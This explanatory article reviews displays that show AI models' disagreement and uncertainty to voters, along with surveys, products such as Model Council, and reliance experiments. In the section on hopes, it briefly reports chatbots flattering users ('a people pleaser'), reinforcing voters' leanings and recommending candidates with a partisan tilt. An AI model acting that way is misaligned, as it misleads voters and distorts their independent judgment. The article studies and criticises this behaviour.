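# Displaying disagreement among AI models and their uncertainty to political users

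## What the displays are and what they are for

A voter who asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini what a ballot measure would do usually gets one answer. The large language model behind the chatbot writes a few fluent paragraphs on who would pay, who would benefit and what would change. The screen doesn't show whether another company's model would have answered differently, or how likely the answer is to be right. Some AI companies and research groups have built interfaces that add this information, hoping users will follow wrong answers less often. These interfaces show several models' answers side by side, or attach a warning, a percentage or an expression of doubt to a single answer.

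Californians had 14 ballot propositions to research in November 2026. In Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026), the reporter David Brancaccio tried three chatbots on his own California ballot, in effect making by hand a comparison that some products now offer. Most people probably use only one chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose, then summarised their records on the issues he raised.

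### How many people ask

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults use chatbots for this purpose, based on a mid-October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. About half of adults use chatbots for something, and election users were 15% of that group, according to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of the election users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had seen or heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. These three figures come from 427 respondents and have a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. Adults under 50 were more likely to use chatbots for election information (11%) than older adults (4%).

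Surveys that ask a broader question find more chatbot use. In February 2026, 13% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they get news from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in April, found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do at least occasionally. In the same poll, 63% were uncomfortable using one to help pick a candidate. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported that 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and that far more were likely to see AI-written election information through Google Search. The 8% is therefore best read as the share of people who deliberately asked a chatbot about this election.

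The Netherlands looks similar. In a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens described by de León, Votta and colleagues, one in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, as did 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34.

### The forms of display

In a hypothetical ballot measure, a county asks voters to let it borrow $500 million for housing and repay the debt through the property tax. A voter wants to know how much this would cost a typical homeowner.

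| Display | What the voter might see |
|---|---|
| Answers side by side | Two columns: model A estimates $60 a year, model B $140 |
| Synthesised comparison | "Both models expect a tax rise. Model B's figure is higher because it assumes higher interest rates." |
| Disagreement flag | A label above the answer: "AI models gave conflicting answers to this question" |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but it would probably cost about $60 a year." |
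| Percentage | "About $60 a year (70% confident)" |
| Highlighted words | One plain answer in which "$60" has a red background |
| Several personas | One model answers as a homeowner, then as a tenant, then as a builder |

A *multi-model display* is an interface that shows two or more models' answers to the same question, either side by side or compared in a summary. Another model, called the *synthesiser model*, usually writes the summary after reading the answers and identifying where they agree and differ. Model Council, from the AI search company Perplexity, has one. A disagreement flag takes up much less of the screen than two full answers, but on its own it doesn't show the voter what the models disagree about.

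Hedges, percentages and highlighting describe the uncertainty of a single answer. Highlighting needs the most explanation. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) coloured words by the probability the model had assigned to them while writing, with strong red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. These probabilities apply to the choice of word and don't show how confident a reader should be in the claim. A model can assign a low probability to "about" because "roughly" would also fit, then assign a high probability to a wrong sum.

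A single model generates every persona's answers, and whoever wrote its instructions decided in advance which points of view the user would see. The personas can still look like a panel of independent advisers.

### Reliance and calibration

Researchers separate what people say about an AI from what they do with its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adopts a definition of trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Reliance* is acting on that party's advice. Someone who tells a pollster that chatbots are untrustworthy, but follows one's advice on how to vote, has relied on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Survey responses saying that a display was reassuring, or that it made users more careful, are therefore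 weak evidence of its effect.

*Overreliance* is following an AI's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting its answer when it is right. Underreliance gets less attention in public debate, but a voter who dismisses a correct account of a measure ends up as misinformed as one who believes a false account.

A display is *calibrated* when the confidence it states matches how often its claims prove true. If a chatbot attaches "80%" to a hundred claims, about eighty of them should be right. Good calibration does not guarantee usefulness. A model that is right 70% of the time could attach "70%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the user could not tell its good answers from its bad ones. Hedges such as "probably" cannot be checked for calibration in the same way, because there is no agreed number for what they mean.

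### The advice-taking experiment

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from one design, called the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 followed such steps. Without the first answer, agreement between the final answer and the AI shows very little, because the participant may have thought so all along. For the same reason, researchers usually exclude questions where the first answer already matched the advice.

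Two rates come out of what remains. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, define them in the form now common in the field:

- Switching rate = cases in which a person dropped a wrong answer for correct advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice correct.
- Keeping rate = cases in which a person held on to a correct answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was correct and the advice wrong.

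The switching rate is technically called relative AI reliance, and the keeping rate is called relative self-reliance. A low switching rate means underreliance, a low keeping rate means overreliance, and ideally both are 100%. Definitions vary slightly between experiments, so their figures are not always comparable. For example, Bo and colleagues also credit a participant for ignoring wrong advice when the participant's own answer was wrong too.

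Both rates are necessary. Suppose a voter and a chatbot disagree on ten questions, and the chatbot is right on eight of them and the voter on two. With no display, the voter always accepts the chatbot's answer. With a general warning ("AI can make mistakes"), the voter accepts only half of its answers, four of the eight right ones and one of the two wrong ones. With a better display, the voter accepts all eight right answers and one of the two wrong ones.

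| | Right advice followed (of 8) | Wrong advice followed (of 2) | Correct final answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| General warning | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Display that tracks errors | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Both displays reduce overreliance from two cases to one. But the general warning does so only by raising underreliance from none to four, and it leaves the voter with three fewer correct answers than no display. An experimenter who counted only how often people followed wrong advice would rate the two displays equally.

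More generally, let *a* be the number of disagreements in which the AI is right and *b* the number in which the person is right, and suppose the person follows the AI in a fraction *f* of cases regardless of who is right. The expected number of correct final answers is *af* + *b*(1 − *f*), which equals *b* + (*a* − *b*)*f*. Whenever *a* is larger than *b*, a display that only lowers *f* reduces the expected number of correct answers. This loss may not appear in laboratory scores, because Bo and colleagues and von Felten and colleagues both showed participants right and wrong advice about equally often. When *a* and *b* are equal, indiscriminate suspicion of the AI doesn't change the expected score. But when a voter asks about an unfamiliar measure, the chatbot is usually right much more often than the voter, so the same suspicion would lead to more wrong answers.

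Real participants often behave like the voter with the general warning. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people difficult reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the contents of jars from photographs. On the reasoning questions, 36.0% of first answers and 46.1% of final answers were correct. If participants had always sided with whichever party was right, 62.1% would have been correct. Some participants saw highlighted words, others a plain disclaimer, and others advice that argued for an answer without stating it. On the reasoning questions, highlighting raised the keeping rate, while the switching rate fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. The disclaimer did best on those questions, improving the balance between the two rates, but it did not improve the balance on the jars. Participants' confidence also tended to rise more after a wrong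 decision about the advice than after a right one.

The study by von Felten and colleagues shows the sharpest trade-off, although it tested no display. Forty-six people diagnosed fictitious patients with help from two AI tools. Each tool was right in half of the cases shown, but one was heavily biased towards a single disease. With the biased tool, the average keeping rate was 75%, compared with 58% for the other tool, and the switching rate was 12%, compared with 55%. People who notice a pattern in a tool's errors may ignore its advice altogether.

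Extra information can also make people less likely to override wrong advice, as it did in an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) that split an AI's advice into its components. The split's effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

It is uncertain how far such results apply to politics. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the design assumes that the person's view can be cleanly separated from the machine's answer. The two are harder to separate in a conversation with a chatbot, because its influence builds up over many turns and a user may accept one sentence of a reply and reject the next. Many voters also have no first answer to a question about an obscure proposition. Having to produce one may encourage thought, in which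 case experiments would understate overreliance in ordinary use.

Neither rate can be calculated for a value-laden question, one that depends on what a person thinks good or fair as well as on facts, because no answer counts as correct. Whether to vote for the invented housing measure is such a question, while whether it would cost $60 or $140 a year has a correct answer, at least in principle.

### Three hopes and what they depend on

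The simplest hope is that the displays will catch errors. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which the rate of errors in basic information was as high as 48%. Omissions are harder for a user to spot. CyberScoop quotes a researcher who found chatbots naming the Republican and the Democrat in a race and leaving out third-party candidates. A second model would expose the omission if it listed every candidate, but would appear to confirm the incomplete list if it left out the same ones. Whether the displays catch errors therefore depends on how far models share them.

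Another hope is that visible disagreement or doubt will prompt people to use their own judgment. Rafael Batista, a researcher NPR interviewed, worries that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, leaving the voter more confident but not much better informed. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Two conflicting answers at least give the reader something to resolve, though the easiest way for a partisan reader to resolve it is to pick the answer that suits their side.

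The last hope is that showing voters several models will spread out the influence that a single model could have on the electorate. If millions of people consult one model, a slight lean in its answers moves many votes in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of friends and local newspapers partly cancel out. On the eve of the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots do recommend candidates. The Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots as voting aids in 2025. According to de León and colleagues, one of the same two parties came out on top in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Showing several models would spread the influence only if they leaned in different directions, and the Dutch test gives some reason to doubt that they do.

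How useful these displays are depends on whether models disagree where they are wrong or mainly where the question is hard to define. It also depends on whether users notice a flag or a percentage, and whether noticing it changes their response to wrong advice more than their response to right advice. Partisans may read the same expression of doubt differently, or treat it as permission to believe what they prefer. Two columns of equal width can suggest that the evidence is evenly matched when it strongly favours one side. On a question of values, it is not obvious what claim a "70% confident" label would refer to.

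## Products that compare several models' answers

In February 2026 Perplexity added Model Council to its search page. The user types one question, and three models answer it separately. CIOL, a technology news site, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 as examples. A synthesiser model then reads the three answers. According to Shapiro (2026) in *Perplexity Launches "Model Council" to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, this model settles discrepancies "where possible" and writes one consolidated answer that shows the remaining differences. A table shows the comparison, according to gend.co's *Perplexity Model Council*, and users can also read all three original answers.

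For the invented $500 million housing measure, the table might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Property tax would rise | Property tax would rise | Property tax would rise |
| Conflict: yearly cost to a typical homeowner | $60 | $140 | $60 |
| Point only one model made | | | Landlords may pass the tax on to tenants |

To handle the conflict over cost, the synthesiser could report both figures, use the $60 that two models gave, or average the three answers to about $87, a figure none of them gave. It could also trace the gap to different assumptions about interest rates, which would help a voter most in judging the figures. Shapiro's phrase "where possible" is compatible with all four approaches. If the synthesiser settles a discrepancy, readers of the summary can't tell that the models disagreed.

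Few voters are likely to use Model Council. It was available only on the web and only with Perplexity's Max subscription, which costs $200 a month according to lucijatomsic's *Perplexity Just Automated Model Testing*. In May 2026, Tax Heal's *Perplexity's "Model Council"* described the same terms, but said people could also use credits to access it through another product, Perplexity Computer. CIOL lists its uses as investment research, large personal decisions, brainstorming and verification, and only verification resembles how most people use chatbots for elections.

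Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had released a free program with a different design in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his short description, and VentureBeat explains the steps. By default, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each answer the question. Each model then ranks the others' answers for accuracy and insight, without being told which model wrote them. A "chairman" model, Gemini 3 by default, reads the answers and rankings and writes the final reply.

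Removing the names should stop a model from favouring an answer because of the company behind it, but the models may still share preferences. When Karpathy used the program to read book chapters, the models consistently praised GPT-5.1 and rated Claude lowest, while he found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred Gemini. That is one person's impression, but if models do tend to favour long answers, all four rankings will reflect that. The models also rank whole answers, so a well-written account of a ballot measure can rank highly despite containing the wrong tax figure, which gives the chairman a reason to use that figure. The program mainly uses disagreement to produce a better answer, whereas Model Council is meant to show it to the reader.

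In March, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced two ways to use more than one model in Researcher, the part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that writes long reports. In Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a judge model adds a cover letter on where they agree, where they diverge and what each alone contributes. In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second improves it before the user sees it. Critique is the default, so users who don't change the setting never see what the two models disagreed about.

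### Choosing the panel and summarising it

Before Model Council's launch, TestingCatalog, a site that reports on unreleased software features, saw a selector that appeared to let users choose the three models. LLM Council users choose models by editing one line of code. Microsoft itself chooses the two companies whose models it uses, and an organisation's administrator must first allow Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's help page. Letting users choose means they can replace a weak model, but it also lets partisans pick models that share their views and then treat the models' agreement as confirmation.

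Council keeps both full reports, so a sceptical reader can check the cover letter against them. A hurried reader will probably read only the letter and so rely on the one model that wrote it, including any lean in which differences it treats as serious and which as minor. If millions of voters read only summaries written by the same model, adding more models to the comparison does little to make influence over the electorate less concentrated.

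Some synthesisers discard more than others. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* (November 2026) presents a mobile app that compares answers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models and accepts only information supported by consensus. This should remove some fabrications, because three models are less likely to produce the same false detail. But it could also remove a true point that appears in only one answer. If only one answer included a race's minor-party candidates, a consensus rule would drop their names, while Model Council's table could include them.

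Makers and reviewers also encourage users to treat agreement as a sign of reliability. CIOL writes that users can move faster when models converge. Microsoft says that users can choose an output "with higher confidence" after comparing the reports, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* treats independent agreement between two models as a stronger signal than one model's answer. Thomson Reuters, in an article on AI advisers for executives, describes the same interpretation but warns that agreement can be dangerous. How strongly agreement indicates reliability depends on *error correlation*, the degree to which models err on the same questions and in the same direction. None of these sources describes a product that shows users an estimate of this correlation.

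The launch announcements and coverage offer no evidence that the displays change what users do. gauravanand reports that Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best earlier system on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, and 2.58 points higher on factual accuracy than Researcher with a single model. An AI model graded the reports. Critique does not display disagreement, and the benchmark measures the quality of reports rather than readers' decisions. Neither CIOL nor Shapiro mentions a test of Model Council with users. A maker could run one and report the switching and keeping rates.

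### How often a disagreement flag would appear

Lenz, a company in Sofia that runs a fact-checking platform, has measured how often leading models disagree about claims that its users want checked. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) reports the first version of the study. In May, five systems each labelled 1,000 recent claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false. The systems were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. All five chose the same label for 328 claims. A flag for any disagreement would have appeared on the other 672. One or two models disagreed with the majority on 540 of these, and no label had a majority on the remaining 132.

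In about half of the splits (329 claims), the two most distant labels were only one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". In the other 343, they were at least two steps apart, including 211 claims that one model labelled true and another false. The set-up may have inflated the number of these larger conflicts, because the models gave a label without an explanation and three of the five could not search the web for recent events.

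In August, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) published a revised version of *Beyond Benchmarks* that tested newer models from five companies on new claims. Every model could search the web and gave a few sentences of reasoning before choosing one of five defined verdicts: true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 997 |
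| All five models chose the same label | 33% | 37% |
| Labels at most one step apart | 33% | 40% |
| Labels two or more steps apart | 34% | 23% |
| Of all claims, "true" against "false" | 21% | 3% |
| Political claims with any disagreement | 70% | 66% |
| Political claims two or more steps apart | 38% | 25% |

(The row for "at most one step apart" leaves out the unanimous claims.) Jordanov and colleagues warn that the two versions' numbers cannot be compared because the scale changed. The fall from 21% to 3% is therefore not evidence that search or better models resolved the conflicts. The revised version is still the better guide to products like Model Council, whose models work inside a search engine.

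Flagging every difference in label would put a warning on about two in three of the political claims, and users might soon learn to ignore it. Flagging only gaps of two steps or more would cut this to one in four, but chatbots normally answer in prose rather than labels, so a synthesiser would have to determine which differences were large enough to flag.

Adding models to a panel also makes disagreement flags more common, even if every model is as good as before. In the revised version, Claude and GPT chose different labels on 33% of claims, Claude and Gemini on 31%, and GPT and Gemini on 39%. A panel of all three would have disagreed on between 39% and about 52% of claims. The rate must be at least 39% because GPT and Gemini alone differed that often. It can be at most about 52% because any disagreement among three models produces at least two disagreeing pairs, and the three pairwise rates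 add up to 103%. With five models, the rate was 63%.

Some of the widest gaps were about definitions. The models' labels ranged from true to false on whether slavery is illegal in every country. The answer may depend on whether slavery counts as illegal in a country that has abolished it but does not punish it as a crime. The labels ranged just as widely on whether the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran, which a voter should be able to settle by checking the Senate's own records. A flag for disagreement would look the same in both cases.

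Disagreement was most common on partly true claims. When at least three models chose "true", all five did so 54% of the time, compared with only 5% for "mostly true". People also find such labels hard to apply. Jordanov cites a collection of fact-checked claims on which human annotators' agreement scored 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Professional fact-checkers can look much more consistent. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) found one conflicting verdict between the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact among 749 matching claims, after adjusting the ratings. But fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and a comparison of adjusted ratings is weak evidence of how often they disagree on borderline claims.

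The models' stated confidence helped somewhat to predict when their labels would conflict. A high score from one model was of little use, because the models gave 76% of their answers a 9 or 10 out of 10. The scores were more useful when compared across the panel. Where at least one model gave 6 or less, the labels were two or more steps apart on 54% of claims, compared with 3% where every model gave 9 or 10. A product could display the panel's lowest score alongside its disagreement flag.

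Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that one chatbot is not enough, although it has published its data for others to check. Jordanov and colleagues ran each claim only once per model, so some disagreements may reflect random variation in a model's answers. The main limitation is that neither version of the study independently established the correct label for each claim. When the labels differ, at least one must be wrong or less accurate, but the study can't show whether the majority was right or how often all five models made the same mistake. Its rates therefore estimate how often a flag would appear, but not how often it would help someone avoid an error.

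### Several personas of one model

Running several models costs more than running one. In October 2026, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues proposed showing several personas instead, which they consider a relatively cheap remedy, in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*. Based on a review of earlier research, they argue that a chatbot's single authoritative voice contributes to three harms: users think less for themselves, their political beliefs narrow, and answers reduce many cultures and values to one. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher respond in parallel. The interface does not combine their answers, so the user has to weigh them.

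Ghosh and colleagues describe eight design choices for showing users several personas. A designer must decide how many personas to show, how much they differ, how to arrange them on the screen and how to label them. The other choices are how much control the user has, whether the personas change during a conversation, which persona gets more weight or goes first, and who chooses the personas. Users who choose their own may include only disagreement they find comfortable. The proposal has not yet been tested with users, and Ghosh and colleagues call for direct comparisons with ordinary chatbots.

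The personas typically share one underlying model, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, so they are not a substitute for several models in catching factual errors. Telling a model to be sceptical changes its tone and the arguments it looks for, but does not add knowledge. If the model has learned the wrong registration deadline, the Fact Checker and the Optimist may both repeat it. Their agreement would then be a *false consensus*, which looks like independent confirmation but has a shared cause. Disagreement between personas is also a poor warning of error, because a Skeptic is told to object whether the answer is right or wrong. Separate models have no such instructions, so a conflict between them is more likely to indicate a real difficulty.

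Ghosh and colleagues cite studies that give further reasons for caution. In one, models that simulated the positions of 277 professional philosophers produced agreement on questions that divide the real philosophers. Another compared models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, and the models performed worse for personas with less education or a lower social class. A "tenant" persona may therefore misrepresent what tenants think. Personas can also drift from their assigned character within about eight turns of conversation.

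Models from different companies may still give the same answers. In Lenz's first version, Jordanov found that Gemini with search and Gemini without it chose the same label on 75% of claims, more than any other pair. In the revised *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini and Grok, which come from different companies, matched on 76%, though on a different scale.

Personas are better suited to questions about values, such as whether to support the housing measure. A homeowner, a tenant and a builder could each raise considerations that the others leave out. But if all three rely on the same wrong estimate of the tax, comparing their answers won't help the voter notice the error.

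## Experiments with panels of AI advisers

The makers of multi-model displays have published little about how people use them, but several research groups have shown participants conflicting AI answers and recorded how they responded. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments, run at the University of Tokyo. Panels of one, three or five AI advisers gave advice to 348 workers from a Japanese crowdsourcing site.

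Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three tasks. In the income task, participants saw the age, education, job and working hours of an American in the mid-1990s and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the recidivism task, they predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years. In the dating task, they predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants made a prediction, read each adviser's prediction and a short explanation, and then predicted again. They also had to pick out the features the advisers had mentioned, so they could not skip the advice.

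Each adviser was a decision tree, not a chatbot. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether a person works more than 40 hours a week. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees and kept 30 to 36 that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right, or 70%. GPT-4o then turned each tree's main reasons into prose. The trees made different mistakes but were equally accurate, so the experimenters could enlarge a panel without changing its members' accuracy.

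### One, three or five advisers

The comparison of panel sizes used 260 of the participants, in groups of about 30. Before seeing any advice, they were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy averaged 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the median participant scored about 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the recidivism task.

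Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although the dating result came close to significance (p = 0.064). Groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the result to larger panels splitting almost evenly more often, which participants found hard to use.

The gains from three advisers look smaller when compared with the accuracy of one adviser alone. Anyone who always copied a single tree would have scored 70%. On the dating task, the typical participant with three advisers scored slightly less than that.

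The size of the panel hardly affected how much people relied on it. Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect.

### Unanimous and divided panels

On a question with two possible answers, three advisers either all agree or split two to one. When they split, Tsuchiya and Baba counted participants as following the panel if they gave the majority's answer. On the income task, participants whose first answer differed from the panel's switched to the panel's answer 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time when it was split. The figures were 56% and 28% on the recidivism task, and 63% and 35% on the dating task.

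These totals combine switches to correct answers with switches to wrong ones. The table separates them into the switching rate (how often people dropped a wrong answer for correct advice) and the keeping rate (how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice). The single-adviser column comes from a different group of participants.

| | One adviser | Three, unanimous | Three, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
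| Income: switching rate | 59% | 90% | 46% |
| Income: keeping rate | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| Income: right in the end | 54% | 57% | 51% |
| Recidivism: switching rate | 36% | 54% | 31% |
| Recidivism: keeping rate | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| Recidivism: right in the end | 49% | 53% | 47% |
| Dating: switching rate | 42% | 59% | 37% |
| Dating: keeping rate | 56% | 32% | 65% |
| Dating: right in the end | 46% | 57% | 48% |

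("Right in the end" is the share of correct final answers among cases where the participant and the panel had first disagreed.)

On the income task, people kept a correct answer against a wrong majority 21% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60% when one adviser dissented. But dissent also made people with a wrong answer less likely to switch to a correct majority's answer, which they did 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% when it was divided. An experiment that measured only overreliance would have missed this drop in switching.

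On the income task, people were much more cautious with divided panels than with unanimous ones, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed 90% of unanimous panels that were right and 79% of those that were wrong, a difference of 11 percentage points. When panels were divided, they followed 46% of right majorities and 40% of wrong ones, a difference of 6 points. The figures for wrong advice are 100% minus the keeping rate.

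Results were slightly better on the other two tasks. People followed wrong unanimous panels more often than correct ones, by 4 points on recidivism and 9 on dating. When panels were divided, they followed correct majorities more often than wrong ones, by 6 and 2 points. Discernment therefore improved by about 10 points on each task, but people followed correct majorities 22 or 23 points less often than correct unanimous panels. As the table shows, their final answers were no more accurate with divided panels than with unanimous ones.

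The rates at which participants kept their answers are imprecise. Unanimous panels were rarely wrong, so many participants probably faced only one or two cases in which they were right and all three advisers were wrong. The large variation between participants also suggests this.

The trees were more often right when they all agreed, so it made sense for participants to follow unanimous panels more than divided ones. Agreement therefore did help them judge which questions to trust the panel on, even though they were poor at spotting its errors among either the unanimous or the divided answers. This probably explains much of the advantage of three advisers over one. The benefit depends on agreement being a good sign of accuracy, which Tsuchiya and Baba made likely by choosing trees that made different mistakes.

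### A single dissenter among five

In the five-adviser panels, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first answers on all three tasks when the advisers split four to one, but not significantly more accurate on any task when they split three to two.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that interfaces should show minority views, because even one dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. For recidivism, the switching rate fell from 68% to 35% when one of the five advisers dissented, while the keeping rate did not change significantly (58% and 50%). But among participants who had first disagreed with the panel, 37% of final answers were correct when one adviser dissented, compared with 67% when the panel was unanimous. A disagreement flag that appears whenever one model in five differs could therefore discourage people from following a majority that is usually right.

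On the income task, participants' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after a unanimous panel of three advisers and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after a divided one. One participant wrote that the advisers sometimes disagreed, "and it confused me".

### Evidence or social pressure

People may follow a majority because they take its view as evidence (informational conformity) or because they want to fit in (normative conformity). In the best-known demonstration of conformity, Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. According to Tsuchiya and Baba, participants gave that wrong answer too in 37% of trials on average.

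The Tokyo results fit the evidence explanation better. On average, participants rated the pressure they felt from the advisers between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, whatever the task or panel size. A few participants described pressure in their comments, and in the recidivism group with five advisers, people who felt more of it switched more often. In two other groups, people who thought the AI more intelligent switched more. But Tsuchiya and Baba tested 18 such correlations, so about one would look significant by chance.

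In a second part of the experiment, another 88 people received advice from three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly from those of people with three plain advisers, but they rated the AI as more useful on the dating task. This suggests that giving one model several personas with names and portraits may make the panel more pleasant without changing how well people use it. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test personas with different values or areas of expertise.

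### Whether agreement or disagreement has the larger effect

Comparing unanimous with divided panels can't show whether agreement made people trust the advice more or disagreement made them trust it less, but the single-adviser group offers a rough baseline. Compared with that group, unanimity moved the switching and keeping rates 17 to 31 points towards following the panel, while division moved them only 2 to 13 points away from it. People facing a divided panel behaved much like people with one adviser. The comparison is imperfect because the questions on which the trees agreed may have differed in other ways from those on which they split.

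*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a cleaner test from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The experimenters asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1. Half also saw two partial verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications.

The experimenters chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not predict accuracy, and the best policy was to ignore it. Participants made no first guess, so the results show how often they followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. These rates are not quite the same as the switching and keeping rates.

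| | Partial verdicts hidden | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflicted: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflicted: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the AI advisers agree made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing them disagree had almost no effect. The experimenters had predicted instead that showing each adviser's answer would help most when the answers conflicted.

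In both experiments, agreement among the advisers persuaded people even when the advice was wrong, but the effect of disagreement differed. In Tokyo, people with a divided panel became a little more cautious than people with one adviser, whereas in Karlsruhe disagreement had no effect. The layout may explain part of the difference, because the Karlsruhe participants still had one overall verdict to follow, while those in Tokyo had to work out the majority themselves. Perplexity's Model Council is closer to the Karlsruhe layout, because its synthesiser model writes one consolidated answer and shows the remaining differences with it. Users of such a product may follow the consolidated answer and overlook the conflict.

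The agreement in the Karlsruhe experiment was also weak evidence, because the same model produced all the verdicts. Participants may have thought two independent sources were confirming each other, but the experiment did not test why agreement persuaded them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing the parts only when they conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance. A disagreement flag already works roughly like this. But if users learn that the flag appears whenever models differ, they will infer from its absence that the models agree, and they may find that just as persuasive.

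On the Tokyo income task, people with a divided panel had a switching rate 13 points lower than people with one adviser, and a keeping rate 11 points higher. If *a* is again the number of disagreements in which the AI is right and *b* the number in which the person is right, the expected change in correct final answers is roughly 0.11*b* − 0.13*a*. The extra caution from a divided panel therefore helps only when the person is right in more than about 54% of the disagreements. Few voters are likely to know enough about an unfamiliar ballot measure to be right that often.

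### Several answers from one model

Other experimenters have shown people several answers from the same model, since its answers can vary between attempts. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) used passages based on ChatGPT's answers from 2023, when it made many more factual errors than current models do. The experimenters asked 252 people which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which the experimenters counted as correct, and others named Germany.

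When the passages agreed, or there was only one, nearly everyone who had first answered differently switched to the AI's answer. This included 36 of the 38 people (95%) who began with a wrong answer and saw only correct passages, and 18 of the 19 (95%) who began with the correct answer and saw only wrong passages. When three passages split two to one, 27 of 38 people (71%) adopted a correct majority answer and 11 of 16 (69%) adopted a wrong one. Disagreement made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it reduced their use of correct advice by about as much. The numbers are small and come from a single question, but the pattern resembles the one in the Tokyo income task.

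Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about comprehension. After adjusting for factors such as the share of correct passages, they found that participants who read inconsistent passages scored higher on three comprehension questions, though the unadjusted averages were similar. The benefit was significant for two passages but not for three. In simulations of more and less accurate models, two passages raised comprehension scores while three lowered them. One participant said that the differences "forced me to stop and consider" the information. Others picked the passage that seemed more fluent or fitted what they already believed, which would be a poor way to settle a political question.

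Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 participants, nearly all students, either one GPT-4 answer or ten at once. One version of the ten-answer display highlighted similar sentences in matching colours. Neither ten-answer version significantly changed participants' ratings of trust, workload or how human the system seemed, but the study was too small to detect modest effects.

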